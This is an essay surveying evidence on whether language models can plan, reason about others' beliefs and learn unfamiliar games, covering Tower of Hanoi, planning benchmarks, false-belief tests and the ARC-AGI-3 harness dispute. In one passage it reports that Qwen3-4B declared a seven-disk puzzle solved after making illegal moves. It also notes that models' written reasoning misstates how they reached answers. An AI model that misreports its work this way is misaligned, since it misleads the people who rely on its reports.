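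The location of errors can help distinguish slips from an inability to plan. Slips should turn up anywhere in the solution and differ between attempts, and the solver should carry on correctly once someone restores the right position. A solver that cannot plan should go wrong repeatedly at moves that require looking ahead, even in short puzzles. The first move in Tower of Hanoi requires looking ahead because the smallest disk must go to the target peg if the number of disks is odd and to the spare peg if it is even.

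Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a small model tested in *BeyondBench* (2025), shows the first pattern. On a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, it made 22 correct moves and then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is illegal. It made more illegal moves and reported the puzzle solved after 63 moves, though the shortest solution takes 127. The model seems to have applied the right strategy but failed to track the disks' positions.

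Claude's failure on River Crossing with three pairs looks more like the second. Even at 99% accuracy per crossing, a solver would complete 11 crossings 90% of the time, so occasional slips can't be the cause. This is the strongest evidence in *The Illusion of Thinking* that a model lacked something more than reliability. It may have lacked practice, since the researchers suspect that such puzzles are rare on the web. Gemini coped with the two-person boat, so the failure doesn't extend to all reasoning models.

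### Following a plan that someone else has made

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. The model then received words from the dictionary and had to keep a running total by repeatedly looking up a number and adding it.

With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models got the first step right every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. Its accuracy on single turns fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models coped better with long histories, but they were no better at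 coping with errors in the history.

So errors are not independent, and we can't reliably predict a model's accuracy on the hundredth step from its accuracy on one step. But this mechanism cannot by itself account for the collapse Apple reported. Planted errors did not affect Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on, and the models that collapsed on the puzzles were also reasoning models.

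The researchers then gave all the words at once and looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed with two words. DeepSeek-R1 managed about 200, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and GPT-5 passed 1,000. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would mean roughly one error in 4,500 steps.

Sinha and colleagues also give a formula for the length H at which a solver's chance of a perfect run falls to s:

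H = ln s / ln p.

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, with a tenth as many errors, it can complete about 693 steps with the same chance of success. The researchers argue that critics have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. This is plausible for Tower of Hanoi, since the models started correctly and giving them the algorithm made no difference. However, the researchers' own task supplies the plan, so it can't show whether models can find one.

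### Planning tests in 2026

Corrêa and colleagues tested whether models can find plans, in a study that they updated in 2026. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. The models could not use tools, any valid plan counted, and a program checked each one. In a second version, random strings replaced all the meaningful names. Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won one of the competition's tracks, provides the comparison:

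| Solver | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in domains with repetitive action patterns and much worse than the conventional planner at directing rovers and lifts. It also needed far more computing power than the planner. Conventional planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

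Recognising the puzzles doesn't explain Gemini's success with random names. Its written reasoning shows that it often did recognise them, for example by identifying Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from its structure. Memory of similar puzzles might then have helped. But it consistently recognised only four of the eight domains. With random names, the number of problems it solved fell from 104 to 97 in those four and from 141 to 134 in the others.

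On PlanBench itself, results still depend on the model and probably on its settings. The 2026 revision of *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved between 97% and 99% of the problems in four domains, including Mystery Blocksworld, while GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49%. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to lack the ability, since the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. Its scores more likely reflect how much it reasoned before answering, because reasoning effort made a large difference to the same model in the queue experiments. When GPT-5.4 instead translated the problems for a conventional planner, and other software checked the translation, the system solved 90% to 100%. This is close to the division of labour that Kambhampati's group had recommended.

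Some failures came from how the test was scored. GPT-5-mini scored 2% on a trip-planning test that counts a travel day as spent in both cities, whereas the model counted it only for the city of departure. Other failures are harder to attribute to scoring. On Sokoban puzzles with corridors 90 to 100 squares long, GPT-5 succeeded 34% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 76%.

### Reasoning in text or scaling?

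The clearest evidence about what caused the change comes from DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share the same underlying network. Neither V3 nor Kimi K2, which has over a trillion parameters, could add two numbers from the dictionary without writing anything down. Written reasoning helped such models considerably, and R1, which DeepSeek trained with rewards to reason in text, did much better still. No increase in model size tested so far has had a comparable effect on long tasks within a single answer.

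In the experiment with one word per turn, larger models still lasted for more turns, even though most of the smaller ones had also mastered the single step. Scaling therefore seems to make each step more reliable, while reasoning in text lets the model carry out many steps in sequence. Corrêa and colleagues think reasoning training probably explains the jump from 20 problems solved by GPT-4.1 to 205 by GPT-5. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the two models for anyone to calculate exactly how much scaling and reasoning training each contributed.

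A model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reaches its answer. GPT-5 gave a wrong explanation for 16 of its 255 correct judgements about syllogisms in words. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) classified over 277,000 steps of written reasoning and found that models rarely revise anything of substance when they "double-check" an answer. In the same study, however, prompting for fuller reflection corrected 43 of 62 cases where self-correction had failed. Much of the written reasoning may be padding, but models perform far worse on long tasks when they write none.

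The claim that language models cannot plan is now false. *What LLMs lack*, an online forum post, makes the narrower claim that models are weak at whatever has not had "a lot of reasoning RL" (training with rewards for correct reasoning). The 2026 results don't refute this narrower claim, because even the disguised problems came from well-known families of puzzles.

Kambhampati's group saw early that reasoning models might be a separate case. In 2024, soon after OpenAI released o1, they asked in a paper's title whether large reasoning models (LRMs) could plan where ordinary language models could not. Their earlier claim has held up well if it was only that larger models trained in the old way would not learn to plan. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the 360 competition problems, and none when the names were removed.

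## Theory of mind

Puzzles about disks and blocks involve only the state of the world, but predicting what a person will do also requires knowing what that person believes, which may be out of date or wrong. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend theory of mind. The term dates from 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Critics have since said that language models lack it.

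The usual test is a false-belief task. Suppose a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label but doesn't look inside. The person taking the test is asked what Sam thinks is in the bag. The correct answer is chocolate, and someone who answers "popcorn" has confused what is true with what Sam has reason to believe. In the other common version, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves the room, and Mark moves it to a box. When John comes back, he will look for the cat in the basket. Children usually start to pass such tests at about four.

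A model could also pass by always repeating the label, or by assuming that people in these stories are always wrong. A good test therefore includes true-belief stories as controls. For example, if Sam looks inside the bag before she reads the label, the correct answer is popcorn.

### The dispute up to 2024

In 2022 Maarten Sap and colleagues tested language models on social common sense and on what characters in stories believe, and concluded that the models lacked theory of mind. Kosinski (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. He reasoned that text is full of people with differing beliefs, so a model that learns to predict text well might acquire the ability as a by-product. An early version of his paper reported that OpenAI's GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90% of his false-belief tasks.

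Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two of Kosinski's stories and changed them so that the character should no longer be mistaken. He gave them to the same model, which he calls GPT-3.5, and recorded how much probability it put on the wrong answer:

| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
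| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes it | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark has phoned John to say that he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

These figures are for questions about what the character believes. When Ullman instead told the model that Sam was delighted to find the transparent bag and asked what she loves eating, its top answer was popcorn, which is correct. He first reported the opposite result because a stray double space in his prompt had changed the model's answer.

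Kosinski then revised his tasks and added controls. The final set had 40 tasks with eight stories each: a false-belief story, three true-belief versions of it, and all four again with the two objects or places swapped. Each story was followed by one question about the facts and one about what the character believed. A model had to answer all 16 questions correctly to solve a task. A model that guessed between two words each time would solve a task once in 65,536 attempts on average.

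GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the average for six-year-olds in earlier studies, although Kosinski scored the models more strictly than psychologists usually score children. GPT-3-davinci-003 solved only 20%, down from 60% of the revised tasks before he added the true-belief stories. This drop is weaker evidence of a shortcut than Ullman's results, because the extra stories also raised the number of questions per task from four to 16. If a model gets all four questions right 60% of the time, and errors are independent, it will get 16 equally hard ones right only 0.6⁴ = 13% of the time.

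Kosinski originally suggested that theory of mind itself may have emerged in language models. In the journal version of *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), he wrote more cautiously of a "ToM-like ability".

By then, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) had applied Ullman's changes to many more of Kosinski's stories in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*. GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time on the original stories about moved objects, but never when the containers were transparent or the object was on them instead of inside. An older model, davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these two changes. The researchers suggest that people rarely write down the obvious, so models learn to predict surprising outcomes. Models trained to be helpful may also treat every detail as relevant, even an unnecessary label.

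### Should one failure outweigh many successes?

Ullman argues that we should not just average such failures with the successes. Suppose a machine answers 100 easy multiplications correctly, such as 3 × 7, and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its score is above 99%, but the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers and never learned to multiply. He adds that people are quick to see minds where there are none, so we should start by strongly presuming that a model has no theory of mind. Shapira and colleagues go further and hold that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task lacks the ability in general.

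One objection is that psychologists don't judge children this way. When young children fail a false-belief task, psychologists often try a simpler version, and some of the children then show part of the ability. Ullman later co-wrote a paper that makes this point, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025). It also cites an experiment in which people, too, did worse on the altered stories than on the originals, though still much better than the models. By Shapira and colleagues' rule, anyone who got one of the altered stories wrong would have no theory of mind. Kosinski gives the example of underprivileged children who failed an intelligence test item because they didn't know what a regatta was. He suggests that GPT-3-davinci-003 may likewise not have understood transparency.

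The multiplication example is convincing because 213 × 261 requires little besides multiplication. The transparent bag question also requires knowledge about plastic and sight, so a model could fail it for more reasons. The question about Mark is a better test in this respect because it needs no new knowledge. But Ullman's version of that story ends with the statement that John and Mark "don't know what happened in the room when they were away", which a hasty reader might take to mean that Mark doesn't know about the move.

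Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested Kosinski's kind of explanation by spelling out one missing step at a time. In one of their stories, a woman is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream with the label "jam", and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on what the story added:

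| Addition to the story | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what it says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining transparency made no difference, so Kosinski's suggestion doesn't seem to fit GPT-4. The model mainly failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* treats this as a gap in the model's world knowledge rather than a failure to represent beliefs. That seems too generous, because inferring what people know from what they can see is central to theory of mind, and the last addition does this step for the model. Still, once told what she knew, GPT-4 could usually infer what she liked, so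 it didn't lack the ability entirely.

### Reasoning models and changed wording

By 2026 the best models were much harder to mislead. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) used new stories based on Ullman's changes, because the originals might have been in the training data. It tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with reasoning on and off. Claude got full marks on ten of the 14 questions with reasoning and averaged 70% on those ten without it. It got zero on the other four in both cases.

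The researchers attribute the improvement to robustness, meaning that the models find the right answer more reliably, rather than to a new kind of social reasoning. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, noting that Jake had just put the toys in. This supports their explanation, because the model evidently had what it needed to answer correctly. They also cite earlier research in which reasoning training mostly helped models find answers they could already reach without it. However, they didn't test this on their own stories by giving the underlying models many attempts, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

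The four questions that Claude failed came from two stories, one with transparent containers and one with a flower that someone moves from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. No model fully solved either. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require the reader to picture the scene. But in Ullman's version of the flower story, the character looks around the room, and they left that sentence out. Without it, a reader could reasonably answer that Adu, who has just come back, thinks the flower is still where he left it. The models' score of zero on this story is therefore weak evidence that they lack any faculty.

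De Haan and colleagues also reproduce another group's results on a reworded set of stories about moved objects, which raise a different doubt about robustness. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Character is wrong | Character is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 |
| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 |

A model that assumed every character was mistaken would score 100% on false beliefs and 0% on true beliefs. The last two models come fairly close to that, so their near-perfect results on false beliefs are weak evidence of how well they track beliefs. Raising reasoning effort from low to high didn't reliably help. Accuracy on true beliefs rose from 37% to 49% for o1 but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% for o3-mini.

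### How much can language statistics explain?

Kosinski's idea that theory of mind could come from reading is also an idea about people, since children might learn about minds partly from language. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested it with 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used 192 short passages in which someone moves an object while another character is either present or absent. For each passage, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the old and new locations as the next word:

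log odds = log P(old location) − log P(new location).

If a model is sensitive to what the character knows, its log odds should be higher when the character missed the move. This was reliably true of 14 of the 41 models. The best models favoured the correct location in 74.5% of the passages, and the average model in 56.4%, not much better than guessing. The 613 people in an earlier experiment, who each read one passage, were right 82.7% of the time. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain in accuracy of about eight points.

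The researchers then used each model's log odds to predict people's answers. If language statistics fully explained those answers, knowing whether the character had seen the move wouldn't improve the predictions. It improved them for every model, so language statistics, as these models had learned them, explain only part of how people answer.

Patterns in text seem to explain a subtler effect. When a passage ended with "John thinks the book is in the" instead of "John looks for the book in the", people were more likely to name the old location. Most models showed the same effect, and the size of the human effect was near the middle of the models' range. Writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that are doubtful or false, and a model can learn this from text.

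The study does not show how much a better learner could get from the same text. It left out the strongest closed models, and its main test did not let models reason in writing. The human score also shows that people do not always get these questions right.

### Inside one model

None of these tests shows how a model arrives at its answer. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) investigates this in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model has 48 layers, each with 40 attention heads, which are components that select earlier tokens and pass information from them to the current one. The goal was to find which of the 1,920 heads affect answers about beliefs, and what each contributes.

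In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner then drives it to Juniper Lane. The question is where Alice would go to find the truck. The answer is Elm Avenue if she didn't see the move and Juniper Lane if she did.

To test a head, the researchers ran the model on one story and recorded the head's output at the last token of the prompt. They then ran the model on a second story, replaced the head's output with the recorded one, and measured how far the model's preference shifted from one street to the other.

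In one kind of story pair, the correct answer to both stories is Elm Avenue. In the first story, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without Alice seeing it, so she still believes it is on Elm Avenue. In the second, she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. If a head carries the information that Alice's belief no longer matches the world, putting its output from the first story into the second should push the model towards the truck's old location in the second story, Juniper Lane, which is the wrong answer to both stories. If the head carried only the answer "Elm Avenue", the swap would not have this effect.

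The heads that tracked this mismatch were mostly in layers 29 to 35. In other pairs, only the answer differed, and the heads that mattered were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Few heads belonged to both groups. When both the mismatch and the answer differed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the two simpler cases, with a correlation of 0.98 across all heads. The model therefore seems to work in two stages, first detecting that Alice's belief is out of date and then retrieving the location that matches her belief. When the researchers removed the mismatch signal just before the second stage, the later heads attended more to the truck's current location. Adding the signal to stories in which Alice saw the move had the opposite effect.

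They then replaced Alice with a photograph. Someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue, the owner moves it, and the question is where the photograph shows it. They also used short Python programs. In Python, `b = a.copy()` creates a separate list that stays the same when `a` changes, while `b = a` only gives the same list a second name. Mostly the same heads tracked the mismatch in all three cases. The heads' effects correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and at 0.87 between beliefs and code.

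The researchers also measured how the mismatch heads' activity differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs, and added that difference to the same heads while the model read stories about beliefs. This signal pushed the model towards the other answer at least as strongly as one taken from belief stories. Signals transferred to the photograph and code tasks had only 23% to 68% of the effect of those tasks' own signals.

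### What do false photographs show?

Psychologists use photograph stories as a control for belief stories, because an outdated photograph resembles an outdated belief but doesn't involve a mind. In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Many researchers take this as evidence that people have machinery specifically for thinking about minds. In Qwen, the attention heads that Sahin and colleagues identified handle both belief stories and photograph stories.

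If theory of mind means machinery used only for minds, these heads don't qualify, but the experiment doesn't rule out such machinery elsewhere in Qwen. It therefore doesn't show that the model only notices outdated information and has no theory of mind. The researchers intervened at the last token of the prompt, when the model may already have worked out whether Alice saw the truck move. For a photograph, that earlier step depends instead on when someone took the picture. If anything in the model is specific to minds, it may be there. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues have found a signal in language models that depends on whether one character can observe another, and that controls whether a change enters the first character's belief.

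The evidence fits better with a different mechanism for at least part of the same ability. A mechanism that also works for photographs can still work for beliefs, and rejecting it only because people use a different one would be mechanistic chauvinism. But it would have to handle the same range of cases. This mechanism chooses between an old location and a current one. Sahin and colleagues didn't test whether it can keep Alice's outdated belief apart from Bob's, or handle what Alice thinks Bob thinks. They used only three story templates and checked only some of their results in a second model, Google's Gemma-2-27B.

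People, too, may have a general mechanism for handling outdated information, plus something extra for minds. A brain study that compares false beliefs with false photographs looks for differences, so it will miss whatever the brain uses equally for both. Deborah Zaitchik's 1990 paper on the photograph task described preschoolers' trouble with both kinds of story, as we would expect if both relied on a shared mechanism.

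Psychologists don't agree on what the human route is. On one account that Hu and colleagues describe, people have a theory of how beliefs lead to actions and apply it in reverse. In terms of probability,

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief).

On one account, people reason that if John walks straight to the basket, he probably believes the cat is there, because he would be unlikely to do so if he thought it was in the box. On other accounts, people imagine what they would do in John's place, or infer his beliefs more directly from visible cues. Until psychologists settle how people do this, nobody can say exactly how much Qwen's process differs from ours.

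Language models have been able to solve false-belief tasks since GPT-4. A critic can still argue more narrowly that they are unreliable at working out what people know from what they can see, hear or read, though most of the evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier. To test newer models fairly, researchers would need new stories that make clear whether the character looks, as many true-belief stories as false-belief ones, and people answering the same questions. They should also test models outside stories, as a 2026 study by Andrei Lupu and colleagues did with Decrypto, a game in which players must consider what teammates and opponents know. The language models did worse than both people and simple programs based on word similarity.

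## Learning an unfamiliar game in the ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet has argued since 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He thinks tests of skill, however hard, don't measure this, because a system can do well on them with abilities built from enormous amounts of data and practice. In his view, language models mostly store skills they already have.

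*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives the current version of this claim. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the organisation in 2024 to run tests based on Chollet's definition. The foundation holds that a language model without step-by-step reasoning can only retrieve patterns from its training data and interpolate between them. It says reasoning models can do more, but only in domains they know well and where software can check their answers during training. The foundation goes too far when it says that human reasoning doesn't depend on domain knowledge in this way, since people reason badly about chemistry if they have never studied it. But most people can learn a new board game in a few minutes, and the interesting claim is that language models can't do anything similar.

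### Two sets of grid puzzles

Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and symmetry, and each has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help.

Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The improvement came from reasoning at length before answering, not from scaling alone, and the foundation reports that models without such reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that take people about five minutes instead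 of 30 seconds. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) identifies that year's main advance as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to a puzzle in response to feedback. In March 2026, about a year after ARC-AGI-2's release, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both tests as effectively saturated. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the competition's Grand Prize that December with 91.25% on hidden puzzles.

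### A game with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning. The prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the player has to discover the rest by acting and watching what changes.

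In the game s5i5, for example, some cells are controls that lengthen, shorten or rotate coloured parts of a mechanism. Another game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games are turn-based and contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so reading and quick reflexes don't help. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine several mechanics. The foundation has made 25 of the games public. It uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its competition.

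The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the player's own number of actions, the score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

If the baseline is 20 actions and a model takes 40, then h/a = 0.5 and the model scores 0.25, or 25%. A model that took ten times as many actions as people would score 1%, but the foundation stops models at five times. An unfinished level scores zero. As printed, the formula allows a level score of up to 132%, whereas the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. In either case, no game can score above 100%.

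Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A player who finishes all five levels with twice the human number of actions scores 25% for the game. A player who keeps the same pace but gets stuck after the third level scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 10%. The final score is the average over all games.

A score of 64% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 64% of the games. A model that finished every level with 25% more actions than people would score 64%, since 1/1.25² = 0.64. A model that matched people on the first four levels of every five-level game but never finished the last would score 67%. The first model would learn slightly inefficiently, while the second would fail whenever the rules got complicated.

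### How people did

To find the baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public in San Francisco. Each person spent 90 minutes on about nine games, with one attempt per game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished every level. This is what it means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games.

A typical person can't solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) solved the whole game. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. The baseline for each level is now the median number of actions among people who completed it, which excludes anyone who got stuck. The baseline was originally the second-best player's number of actions, but this allowed one lucky run to set an unreasonable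 standard.

Language models did far worse. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%. The foundation also had evidence against blaming the low scores on poor perception of the grid or trouble with the answer format. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University built, so it could evidently read the board and use the controls. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that the success came from handmade strategies that did not carry over to new games.

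### What the harness let the model remember

Memory was a third possible factor. The foundation knew that long games could exceed a model's context, the text it can take into account at once. The Duke harness addressed this by letting the model search its own history with code. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that scores from the official harness understated what the company's models could do.

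GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official test. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept a record of its moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI replaced this setup with two features of its ordinary developer interface. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

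In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra both ways. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves its private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. These are the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, on the games reserved for commercial models:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
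|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Later models show a similar gap. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%.

### Hidden ability or borrowed ability?

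One possible explanation for the gap is that Astra could already learn the games, but the standard harness hid this by making it forget what it had worked out. The scores at different levels of effort support this. With the standard harness, more reasoning before each move raises the score a lot, as it would if the model had to work out the game again every turn. With the adapter, effort makes little difference. The explanation also fits the odd result in the table, where Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning, perhaps because a model with its private reasoning switched off thinks in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs, so some of the difference may be noise.

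A harness that erases a model's reasons after every move gives the model a handicap that none of the human players in San Francisco had, since they could remember why they had pressed a key a minute earlier.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues instead that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system. With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra beat its own best score with the standard harness by 34 points, so the software mattered more than how much the model reasoned. TNW also notes that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, still a very large gain.

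Memory management is arguably part of the ability too, since someone learning a game has to decide what is worth remembering. The standard harness leaves that decision to the model, and Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% under it, higher than either version of Astra. So a model can do quite well with only its own notes, and part of Astra's lower score probably reflects a real weakness in choosing what to write down.

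But the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. It stores and condenses what the model has worked out, whereas a harness with handmade strategies does some of that work for the model. The foundation showed the extreme case with a harness that replays recorded human solutions and gets a perfect score on the public games without learning anything. Storage alone doesn't produce the ability, because Sol had the same two features and reached only 38.3%. That comparison is a little rough, since Sol played the public games and Astra the private ones. ARC Prize's own documents conflict on which set is harder, with the paper naming the private games and the testing policy the public ones.

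Chollet had drawn this distinction in July, before Astra came out. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By that standard the 99.9% counts, at least as evidence about a model with ordinary working memory. A critic who says the bare model lacks the ability has to define "bare", because the network keeps nothing between requests and even the standard harness gives it a notebook. Whether models lack long-term memory that lasts from one task to the next is a separate question.

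ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. On the games that Astra solved with both setups, the adapter runs took less than a third as long and used about half as many tokens.

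### Fewer actions than people

Before the release, ARC Prize thought that a machine might eventually solve the games but would still need much more trial and error than a person. However, at maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that has understood a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

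Astra's notes partly show how it did this. In s5i5 it recorded the length of each coloured part and the position of each control, then wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is a colour. It was tracking the game's state and using it to plan, in a shorthand it had made up. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models only retrieve stored patterns, though the notes are not mechanistic evidence and may leave out part of how Astra chose its moves.

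The comparison favours the machine in one way, because it counts actions but not the thinking between them. The human testers earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for solving it in few moves, so they had little reason to stop and think when they could press a key to see what happened. Astra did not know how ARC Prize would score it either, but it may deliberate more between moves. Its run at maximum effort cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet defines intelligence in terms of efficiency, and Astra is efficient in how much experience it needs with a game but not in how much money it uses.

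ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Unlike much of life outside them, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, always respond to the same action in the same way, and share one simple format. ARC Prize had already said when it released the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

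Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, reacted similarly. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and felt vindicated that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had urged AI researchers to pursue for nearly a decade. He thought the key unknown was how robust the ability was, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

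### Could practice explain the jump?

The private games were new to Astra, but it might have been trained on thousands like them. The foundation thinks something similar happened with the earlier tests. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention the test or say which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching the test's colour code. The foundation infers that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC-AGI data. It also describes how a lab could go further by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the correct reasoning, repeating this millions of times.

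Chollet had warned that this might happen again. In a February 2026 post, quoted in a forum exchange involving intenex, he expected leading models to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, but said that scores would "go up fast" if the big labs targeted it. Saturation took about seven months. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a broad set of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, no better than the model it replaced. Targeted practice would explain a huge gain on ARC-AGI-3 without a gain on the general index, but so would a real improvement in exploring and planning that the index doesn't measure.

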